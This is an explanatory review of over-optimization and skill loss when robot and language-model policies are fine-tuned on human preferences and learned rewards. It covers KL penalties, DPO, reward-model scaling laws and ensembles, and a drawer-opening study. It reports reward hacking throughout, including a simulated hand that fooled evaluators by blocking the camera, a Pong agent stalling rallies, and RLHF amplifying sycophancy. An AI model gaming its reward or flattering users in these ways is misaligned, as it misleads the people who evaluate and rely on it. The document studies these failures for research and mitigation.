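# Over-optimization and skill loss when robot policies are fine-tuned on human preferences

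## Preference fine-tuning and the two ways it fails

Preference fine-tuning adapts a robot that can already do a task to the way a particular person wants it done. It starts from a policy, usually a neural network, that converts the robot's sensor readings into its next action. The policy has already learned the task from recordings of people doing it. Someone then compares examples of the robot's behavior and says which they prefer, and further training makes the preferred behavior more frequent. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for steering robots with such comparisons, gives typical preferences, such as wanting the robot to move faster, take a different path, or leave the object in a different final position.

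Suppose a robot sets cups on a table for an owner who wants the handles to point outward. Training on the owner's comparisons can go wrong in two ways. The robot can learn behavior that scores well but isn't what the owner wanted, which is over-optimization. It can also become worse at picking cups up and putting them down, which is skill loss.

### The base policy

The base policy is the pretrained policy before any preference training. Much of the robot work starts from one of two kinds of base policy.

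A diffusion policy takes the latest few observations and a block of random noise the size of a short action sequence, then removes a little noise at each step until only usable actions remain (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025). The robot executes them, takes new observations and repeats the process. Because every sequence starts from fresh noise, the same scene can lead to different actions. The policy is therefore a probability distribution over behaviors, and training shifts the probabilities. Chen and colleagues, whose *FDPP* method fine-tunes such policies on human preferences, say that training a robust diffusion policy usually takes 100 to 200 human demonstrations for a single task.

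A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so one network can serve many tasks. OpenVLA and π0.5 appear repeatedly in preference work. Despite their size, these models can still fail on a particular robot. When Rho and colleagues ran π0.5 on their own robot arm, with the task of moving a cube to a plate, it failed every time until they trained it on 100 demonstrations. They used the resulting policy as their base policy.

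### Comparisons and the learned reward

Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of two behaviors and a label recording which one a person preferred. The behaviors vary considerably in length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips of one to two seconds, which people compared in three to five seconds. Chen and colleagues used single moments, with 1,024 pairs for each preference. Others compare whole rollouts, each of which is one run of the policy from the start to the end of an episode.

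To turn such labels into something a policy can train on, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each behavior a hidden number, its reward $r$, and sets the probability that a person prefers behavior A to behavior B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better behavior a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap counts: adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. The model allows for inconsistent answers when two behaviors are close, but it treats people as nearly infallible when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous and assumed that one answer in ten was random.

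A learned reward is a network trained on these labels so that the preferred behavior in each pair tends to get the higher score. People build one because it can also score behavior that nobody has compared, but those scores can be wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the learned reward stayed close to zero wherever the sampled rollouts had not gone, which reflected missing data rather than the annotator's opinion. "Preference signal" is the broader term for whatever carries the preferences into training, whether a learned reward or the labeled pairs themselves.

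### Reward minus distance

The older training route is reinforcement learning. The policy acts, the learned reward scores the result, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left alone, this process will follow the score anywhere, including into behavior unlike anything in the labeled pairs. Researchers therefore charge the policy for its distance from the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and comes out in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. For a new policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$ it is

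$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right],$$

the average, over behaviors $\tau$ that the new policy produces, of how much more probable each has become. Suppose the base policy sets a cup down handle-outward in one rollout out of four, and the new policy always does so but is otherwise unchanged. Every behavior it shows is then four times as probable as before, and the divergence is $\log 4$, about 1.39 nats.

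That version, called reverse KL, averages over the new policy's behavior. Forward KL averages over the base policy's behavior, and the two values can differ greatly. In the cup example, forward KL is infinite because the new policy never does something the base policy did three-quarters of the time. Reverse KL penalizes new behavior heavily but abandoned behavior only lightly. Forward KL heavily penalizes abandoning behavior, which matters when fine-tuning could erase old skills.

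With the reverse version as the charge, the training objective is expected reward minus β times KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models, gives two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy near the behavior on which the learned reward is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

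The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The fine-tuned policy gives each behavior its base probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by the constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. When β is large, all the multipliers are close to 1 and the policy barely changes. As β shrinks, the multipliers differ more, until the highest-scoring behaviors have nearly all the probability. A behavior with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability at any β.

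Invented numbers for the cup robot show the effect. Out of 100 base rollouts, 80 end with the cup standing, and in 15 of those the handle points outward. The other 20 end with the cup on its side, and in 10 of those the handle points outward, since a fallen cup can land either way round. The reward is 1 if the handle points outward and 0 otherwise, whether or not the cup is standing.

| β | Handle outward | Cup standing | Both | KL from base (nats) |
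|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 25% | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 10 | 27% | 79% | 16% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 48% | 74% | 29% | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 61% | 57% | 1.12 |

At each step down the table, the owner gets more of what they asked for, but also more fallen cups. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what robots do when they train against learned rewards, derives the general rule. When β is large, an outcome becomes more frequent if and only if its average reward exceeds the average over all the base policy's rollouts. Fallen cups average 0.5 here against 0.25 overall, so they become more frequent. When β is small, the result depends on which outcomes occupy the very top of the score range.

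### Training on the pairs directly

The second route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the reward stands alone on one side:

$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + \beta \log Z.$$

$Z$ is very hard to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards, and for two behaviors in the same situation $Z$ is the same and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the base policy and the labeled pairs, with $\tau_w$ for the preferred behavior and $\tau_l$ for the other:

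$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau_w)}{\pi_0(\tau_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau_l)}{\pi_0(\tau_l)}\right)\right].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats training as a classification problem. For each pair of behaviors, the policy should make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one than it is under the base policy $\pi_0$. The pairs that the policy currently misclassifies get the most weight. *STARE-VLA* (2025) applies a DPO-type loss to OpenVLA and π0.5, using successful rollouts as the preferred examples, failed rollouts as the rejected ones, and a frozen copy of the base policy as $\pi_0$.

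DPO removes the reward model and the need to run the robot during training, but it still depends on which rollouts people compared. If the two rollouts in every pair differ only in where the handle points, the loss contains information only about the handle's direction.

### When the signal overrates something

Over-optimization occurs when further training raises the preference signal's score while a true measure falls or an unwanted behavior grows. A true measure is an outcome measured independently of the signal, such as task success read from a simulator's state. Over-optimization is caused by errors in the signal. For example, the cup robot's learned reward might score the final camera image and give a high number to any scene with an outward handle, whichever cup the owner had asked for. The robot can then earn a high score by turning a cup that was already on the table, and it may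 do so with perfect dexterity.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post of 13 June 2017 on the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case of this kind, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an item. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that a person judging a flat picture would think it was grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, and they report that this fixed the problem. The post gives no success rates, but it is the original account, because the paper by Christiano and colleagues covers eight simulated robotics tasks and a set of Atari games, none of which involves grasping.

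The cause of this failure is easier to isolate than in most cases. The mistake was in the human labels, so even a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have reproduced it. The failure also wasn't skill loss, because the agent started with random actions and had no pretrained grasp to lose.

The learned reward can also be wrong even when the labels are right. Christiano and colleagues found that when they fitted the reward only to comparisons gathered at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long rallies. The agent was maximizing only the part of good play that the early comparisons had captured.

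Luo and colleagues measured over-optimization in a present-day robot policy. They trained a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that judges camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of rollouts in which the robot opened a different drawer and left the middle one shut rose by 10.9 points. They call this a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot does the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name, and the requested task fails. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, too little to distinguish from no change. Skill loss cannot explain the increase in wrong-object failures under Robometer, because the policy also got better at the task.

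### When the signal is silent about the task

Skill loss is a fall in the policy's ability to do tasks that the base policy could do, and it can happen even when the signal contains no mistakes. Even if the owner of the cup robot labels every pair correctly and the learned reward reproduces those labels perfectly, neither the labels nor the reward measures grip, because the owner was asked about handles.

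Real preference data usually has this shape. For one of their block-stacking preferences, Chen and colleagues had pairs labeled by the angle between two blocks. Such a label can be correct even when a block is lying on the floor. They state that the fine-tuning reward does not include the original task, and they rely on the KL penalty to preserve the policy's ability to do it. A single overall verdict is hardly better. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) discuss a robot that lays a table, where one attempt may be faster and the other safer. An annotator who has to name one winner leaves no record of which quality decided the choice, so Torne and colleagues ask for a separate comparison on each quality.

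A reward that doesn't measure task success does harm in two ways. The first appears in the table of invented numbers, where success falls because failed rollouts happen to score higher on the reward than the average rollout. If fallen cups had shown an outward handle only as often as standing ones, the exact solution would have left the share of standing cups at 80% for every β.

The formula does not cover the second mechanism. The exact solution only reweights behaviors that the base policy already has, but training a network changes parameters that many behaviors share. Luo and colleagues note that full fine-tuning also creates new behavior. An update that turns the wrist further may also change when the fingers close, and a reward for handle direction can correct this only if the cup's handle ends up pointing the wrong way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists this erosion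 of pretrained behavior as a general risk of reward-based training.

How much fine-tuning harms task success depends on the preference. Success rose in Chen and colleagues' stacking tasks because well-aligned blocks also stack well, but it fell in a pushing task where the preference ruled out the direct route.

### Telling them apart

The two failures can occur together. For example, a cup robot may turn the wrong cup and also drop cups more often. They can also occur separately, as the drawer and handle reward examples show, so a fall in task success doesn't show which one has happened. In one set of experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the action network and trained only a small selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise samples to feed it. In the two runs that concentrated most on the top-scoring samples, wrong-object failures became dominant and success fell, even though the action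 network kept all its original skills.

Task success can fall even when nothing malfunctions. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) includes a simulated user whose preferred drop position lies just outside the goal, so a robot that obeys this user fails the task. Better labels or better protection of skills will not solve this problem. Someone has to decide whether the preference or the task comes first.

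Writers do not always separate these cases. In one sentence, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in success under a weak KL penalty both to over-fitting to the reward and to forgetting the task. If task success is the true measure, a decline under a reward that does not measure it does fit both definitions. The remedy depends on whether the score measured its intended target accurately. If it did not, the signal needs repair, for example by showing evaluators the depth of the scene, collecting comparisons on the new behavior, or adding pairs in which the robot handles the wrong cup. If the handle scores were accurate but the cups are falling, more handle comparisons will not help, and training needs something that represents the task, such as a success term in the reward or demonstrations mixed into the updates. The KL penalty affects both problems because it limits all change, whether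 that is a turned handle or a weakened grip.

Diagnosis therefore takes at least two measurements. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized manipulation, has a task much like the cup example, in which the robot must pick up the white mug by the handle and put it on the left plate. It scores the placement and the handle grasp separately, and counts the grasp only if the placement succeeded. A drop in the grasp score could therefore come from either failure, and the placement score is needed to tell which.

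### The order of work

The first step is to test the signal, partly because this takes few rollouts. Luo and colleagues' check on a reward uses one pass of 120 to 512 rollouts from the base policy, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, and a flaw found at that stage wastes no training. The next step is to choose the objective: a learned reward or DPO, the value of β, the direction of the KL divergence, and whether the reward includes the task. The method for protecting old skills must also be chosen before training starts, because it determines which parameters may change and what data goes into each update. Training then involves saving checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at successive points, and testing each one against true measures of both the preference and the old tasks. Those measures should determine when to stop, because they can rise and then decline, while the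 signal's own score may keep rising long after the best checkpoint.

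## Over-optimization in language models and what carries over to robots

The most systematic measurements of how a learned reward diverges from a true measure of quality come from language models, where a sample takes seconds of computing and doesn't risk breaking equipment. The starting point is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how far a policy can train against a learned reward before the real quality of its answers starts to fall.

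### A reward model in place of people

The true measure of a written answer is what people think of it, but tracking that through a whole training run takes a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained other reward models, the proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and stand for the learned reward in a real project. The researchers could then check the gold score at any point while training a policy against a proxy.

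The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This changes no parameters, but it moves the distribution of answers away from the base policy by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 5.9 nats when n is 1,000. The second method was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the policy in many small steps.

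### The fitted curves

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain over the base policy, α sets how fast the score rises early on, and β sets how strongly the decline counteracts that rise. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight.

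If α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n curve, the slope is $1 - 0.2d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = 5$, or 25 nats, with a gain of 2.5. At $d = 10$, or 100 nats, the gain is back to zero. A proxy score that kept its initial slope would show gains of 5 and 10 at those two points. These coefficients make the arithmetic easy but aren't realistic, since best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach 25 nats. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. That run was a fair test of the formula because they had chosen it after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers.

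The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks near $d = 4.5$ (20 nats) and returns to zero near $d = 12.2$ (148 nats). The policy loses all its gains at 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The formula can't be right very close to the base policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

Ordinary random error in the proxy doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for noise. The gold score would rise only half as much as the proxy score, but it would still rise. For it to fall, the proxy must be less accurate on the outputs the policy ends up producing than on its training data. Gao and colleagues expect that this accounts for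 most of the fall. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, so the proxy still rewards length after extra length stops helping.

### Proxy size, data and the penalty

In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew while α could stay the same for every proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

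Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons helped. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not change it.

Changing the weight of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the base policy. A heavier penalty made training settle closer to the base policy, which has the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

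They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an engineer who knows a safe KL distance for one method can infer little about a safe distance for the other.

The experiments could not include labels that misstate what people want, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues give the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp as an example of what they left out.

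### Decline without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They ran each method at seven penalty weights. Their true measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

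With all three losses, the win rate rose with distance and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their curve, so the data don't establish that the logarithmic form is the right one.

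The cause can't be quite the same as before, since no reward model is scoring unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can minimize the loss. For example, there might be three possible answers, A, B and C, with A and B equally likely under the base policy. If the data compare only A with B, and annotators split evenly, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A and B remain equally likely. A policy that divides its answers 50/50/0 then has the same loss as one that divides them 5/5/90, even though the data contain no information about whether C is any good. Real preference data also leave out most possible answers. When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

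Rafailov and colleagues remark that over-optimization has also persisted when such methods are applied to control, which includes robotics, but they give no measurements of it there.

### Errors that cost almost no divergence

Early stopping gives at least some protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects at all depends on how often the reward makes extreme errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

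Suppose a policy shifts 0.1% of its behavior to something the reward scores at 10,000, which raises its average reward by 10. If the base policy exceeds a score $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, a light tail, the shift adds about 10 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. If the probability is $1/x^2$, a heavy tail, it adds only about 0.01 nats. With the heavy tail, shifting even less behavior to still higher scores can produce the same gain with less divergence. In the limit, the average reward grows without bound while the KL divergence goes to zero. Nearly all of the policy's behavior is unchanged, so the true measure stays at the base policy's level.

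Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Scores from the Starling 7B reward model on 16,000 answers by Llama 7B looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for extreme inputs, but using the best one they found 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence for almost no extra reward. They therefore proved that the heavy-tailed failure is possible but did not find it in the reward models they examined. They also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, so the light-tailed result does not guarantee improvement either. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, though it can still overrate the wrong behavior.

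### Ensembles and their common mistakes

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with open models and tested whether combining several proxy reward models reduces over-optimization. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators usually agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time.

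The differences between these rules show up when one proxy is badly wrong. Suppose four proxies score one answer 2 and the fifth scores it 7, while all five score a second answer 2.5. The mean favors the first answer, 3 to 2.5. The lowest-score rule gives the first answer 2, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it 1. Both rules therefore choose the second answer, which still scores 2.5 because the proxies agree on it.

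In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, even with the flipped labels, but it did under the mean. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, and the final gold score was significantly lower. This refines the earlier finding about early stopping by showing that a penalty can prevent over-optimization on its own but reduces the real improvement.

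Ensembles only catch mistakes on which their members disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues' members did. Even the better ensembles left some exploits in place, because every member made the same mistakes. Ensembles also take more compute than a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less, including several output heads on one network and a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several.

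*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, the kind of error that a whole ensemble could share. The paper's method updates the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activations, which differed visibly between over-optimized and normal answers.

### Accurate rewards that train poor policies

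A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how good the resulting policy will be. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 base-policy answers and gives its top score to the remaining one, which is bad. Its average error is tiny, but choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled answers returns a bad one 63% of the time. A theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues states the general point in its title: low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one available. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found in experiments that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also found that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not necessarily mean a better policy after training.

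Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for more predictive tests of reward models. They tested 14 existing reward models on mathematics problems, where the true measure is whether the answer is correct. For each model, they plotted the true and proxy best-of-n curves up to 1,024 answers and divided the area between them by the area under the true curve. This measure correlated well with the results of PPO training ($r^2$ above 0.7), but required more than 500,000 model runs per reward model.

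They then tried 16 tests that take less compute. One common design pairs a correct solution written by a human with a wrong answer from a language model. For one of their two policies, this design's scores had almost no relation to the measured over-optimization ($r^2$ of 0.03). Comparing three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models raised $r^2$ to 0.94. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass the common test based on length or style. However, the designs that matched measured over-optimization most closely weren't the best predictors of PPO results.

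### Predicting which behavior will grow

Some failures can be predicted before training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied answers that endorse a user's false belief. They derived the rule that, under a heavy penalty, language model behavior that scores above average becomes more frequent. Luo and colleagues apply the same rule to robots.

A test of the rule used prompts containing a mistaken belief, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

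The remedy they propose subtracts a fixed amount λ from the score of every sycophantic answer, just enough to hold the share of such answers at the base policy's level. They prove that this is the smallest possible departure, in KL terms, from ordinary training, though they have not tried it in training. The formula works equally well on the invented cup robot. With penalty weight β, it gives

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{fallen}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{standing}]}.$$

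At β = 1 this comes to 0.34. With 0.34 subtracted from the score of every fallen cup, 80% of cups stay standing, compared with 74% under the uncorrected reward. The share of rollouts with the handle pointing outward falls from 48% to 45%, but the share with the cup standing and its handle outward rises from 29% to 31%.

The correction needs a detector for the bad behavior, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. A fallen cup is easier to detect than the endorsement of a false belief, which can depend on tone and framing.

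### What changes when the policy moves a robot

The most useful difference between the two domains is that a simulator can measure a robot's task success directly. It records whether the cup is standing, so researchers don't need a gold model to approximate success. The nearest equivalent in language is the mathematics accuracy that Kim and colleagues used. However, direct measurement covers only part of the problem. A simulator can report a handle's angle, but not whether a movement feels too abrupt to the person nearby, and a rising success rate can hide a growing failure, as the drawer policy showed.

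KL distances measured in language models don't carry over to robots. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, while a robot's actions are continuous, and their KL divergence depends on how much the base policy varies. If a policy's actions are normally distributed along one axis, moving the mean by 1 mm adds 0.5 nats per action when the base policy's standard deviation is 1 mm, but only 0.005 nats when it is 1 cm. Over 100 actions, the same shift adds up to 50 nats in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A peak at 25 nats in a language experiment therefore can't be used as a target for a robot arm.

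Robots also differ from language models in what follows an action. After a language model writes a token, its next input is exactly the old text plus that token. A robot that closes its fingers slightly early may tilt the cup, and must then act from a view that is rare or absent in its demonstrations. Small drops in the reliability of each action add up over a long task. If each of 100 consecutive actions goes well 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds in 90% of rollouts. At 99% per action, it succeeds in 37%. A penalty on the change in actions doesn't directly measure where those actions lead. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who show that such a penalty can be ineffective and suggest limiting changes in the states that the policy visits. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence has the same heavy-tail weakness when it is used to limit those changes.

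Physical uncertainty also limits the theorem. The proof for language models assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, as appending a token does. A robot policy can raise the probability of a movement, but it can't control how a cup bounces. If an extreme score depends on a lucky bounce, the policy may be unable to produce it reliably. The arithmetic about tails still holds, but the guarantee that some policy can exploit them doesn't automatically carry over to robots.

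Preference sets for robots are small. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 pairs per preference, fewer than the 2,000 at which the language proxies began to learn, yet the resulting rewards worked well enough to change how the robot behaved. This is probably because the angle between two blocks is much simpler to learn than the quality of answers to every kind of request. The 2,000 figure is therefore not a minimum for robots. The concern about uncompared answers is, if anything, more serious for robots, because a continuous movement almost never repeats exactly and a thousand pairs leave most possible movements uncompared.

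### Robot counterparts

The rule about which behavior will grow carries over most closely, since Luo and colleagues saw the corresponding failure in the drawer task. Their selector experiment also resembles best-of-n sampling, and the runs with the strongest selection failed as expected from the language-model results. Chen and colleagues found that task success fell under a weak KL penalty, which corresponds to the downward part of the gold curve, although forgetting may have contributed to the fall.

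Other results come only from language models. These include Gao and colleagues' trends with proxy size and data, the ensemble results of Coste and colleagues and of Eisenstein and colleagues, and the tail measurements of Kwa and colleagues. Ensembles might help with robots when the reward models give different scores to unfamiliar scenes. They would not help with the simulated hand held in front of the camera, because five reward models trained on the same mistaken labels would all give it a high score.

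The fitted curves also come from text, and Gao and colleagues listed other environments as future work. The time required is a serious obstacle to repeating them on hardware. Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts in about 700 GPU-hours. The same 12.5 million samples as one-minute robot rollouts would take nearly 24 years. A smaller experiment could measure success rates at ten checkpoints. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 rollouts, so ten checkpoints need roughly 10,700, or 178 hours at a minute each, to produce one curve for one task and one reward. Simulation makes this practical, but on a physical robot an engineer is more likely to have a few noisy points on either side of a peak than a formula that predicts where the peak will be.

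## Testing the preference signal before training

Before training a policy on a learned reward, engineers usually check that the reward scores successful rollouts above failed ones. During training, they usually check that the policy's success rate rises. *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint by Luo and colleagues, found that a reward can pass both checks while training makes a robot more likely to act on the wrong object. It also gives a way to predict this failure before training, using the base policy's rollouts.

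### Robometer and the usual tests

The main reward in their experiments was Robometer. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues built it from a vision-language model and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot (*ROBOMETER*, 2026). It takes a written instruction and frames from a video of a rollout. For each frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one follows the instruction better.

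Liang and colleagues generated the pairs automatically instead of asking annotators to compare those videos. They matched a success with a failure, a video of the instructed task with a video of another task, or an ordinary video with one partly played backwards. Robometer therefore measures task completion rather than one user's tastes, but a policy can exploit its errors in the same way.

Robometer did well on the usual tests. On new videos, its final scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful rollouts, where 1 is perfect agreement. RoboReward-4B, which grades a whole video from 1 to 5, reached 0.50. On a physical robot, up to 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when using RoboReward. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward did worse because it often gave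 the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### Training on the drawer task

Luo and colleagues found the same error in Robometer. In their main simulated task, a robot must open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The drawer above starts partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and fails to open the middle one.

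The base policy, a diffusion policy with 251.7 million parameters in its action network, was trained only on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts. Another 14.1% were wrong-object failures, and in most of the remaining 68.7% the policy made little progress on anything.

Each training run used PPO for 40 iterations of 126 rollouts, with every parameter of the action network trainable. The reward, given at the end of each rollout, was Robometer's probability that the task was complete. In the control runs, the reward was instead how far the middle drawer had opened, measured by the simulator as a fraction of 54 mm. The base policy, task and training algorithm were the same, so the difference in results comes from the reward.

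| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The average increase was 9.2 points larger than in the five control runs (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). After three more runs with each reward on a second machine, the estimated difference was 8.3 points.

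The effect was smaller with a second base policy, which had already been trained on learned rewards. Wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points under Robometer and fell by 1.6 points under a completion reward. For the Robometer runs, Luo and colleagues compared the rollout from each test seed before and after training. Training mostly taught the policy to finish opening a drawer where it had previously achieved nothing, though too often it opened the wrong one. Among failures of other kinds, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

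The researchers then tested the policies from the first set of experiments on a physical robot arm, a Franka Research 3, with no further training. They ran 120 trials each for the base policy, the Robometer policies and the control policies. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% under the base policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after control training. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and to 20.0% after control training.

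### What the overall accuracy hides

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a reward separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the base policy's 512 drawer rollouts.

That number averages over two very different comparisons. Against other failures, successes had an AUROC of 0.914. Against wrong-object failures they had only 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. Since 352 of the 424 failures were of the other kind, they dominated the average:

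$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 = 0.850.$$

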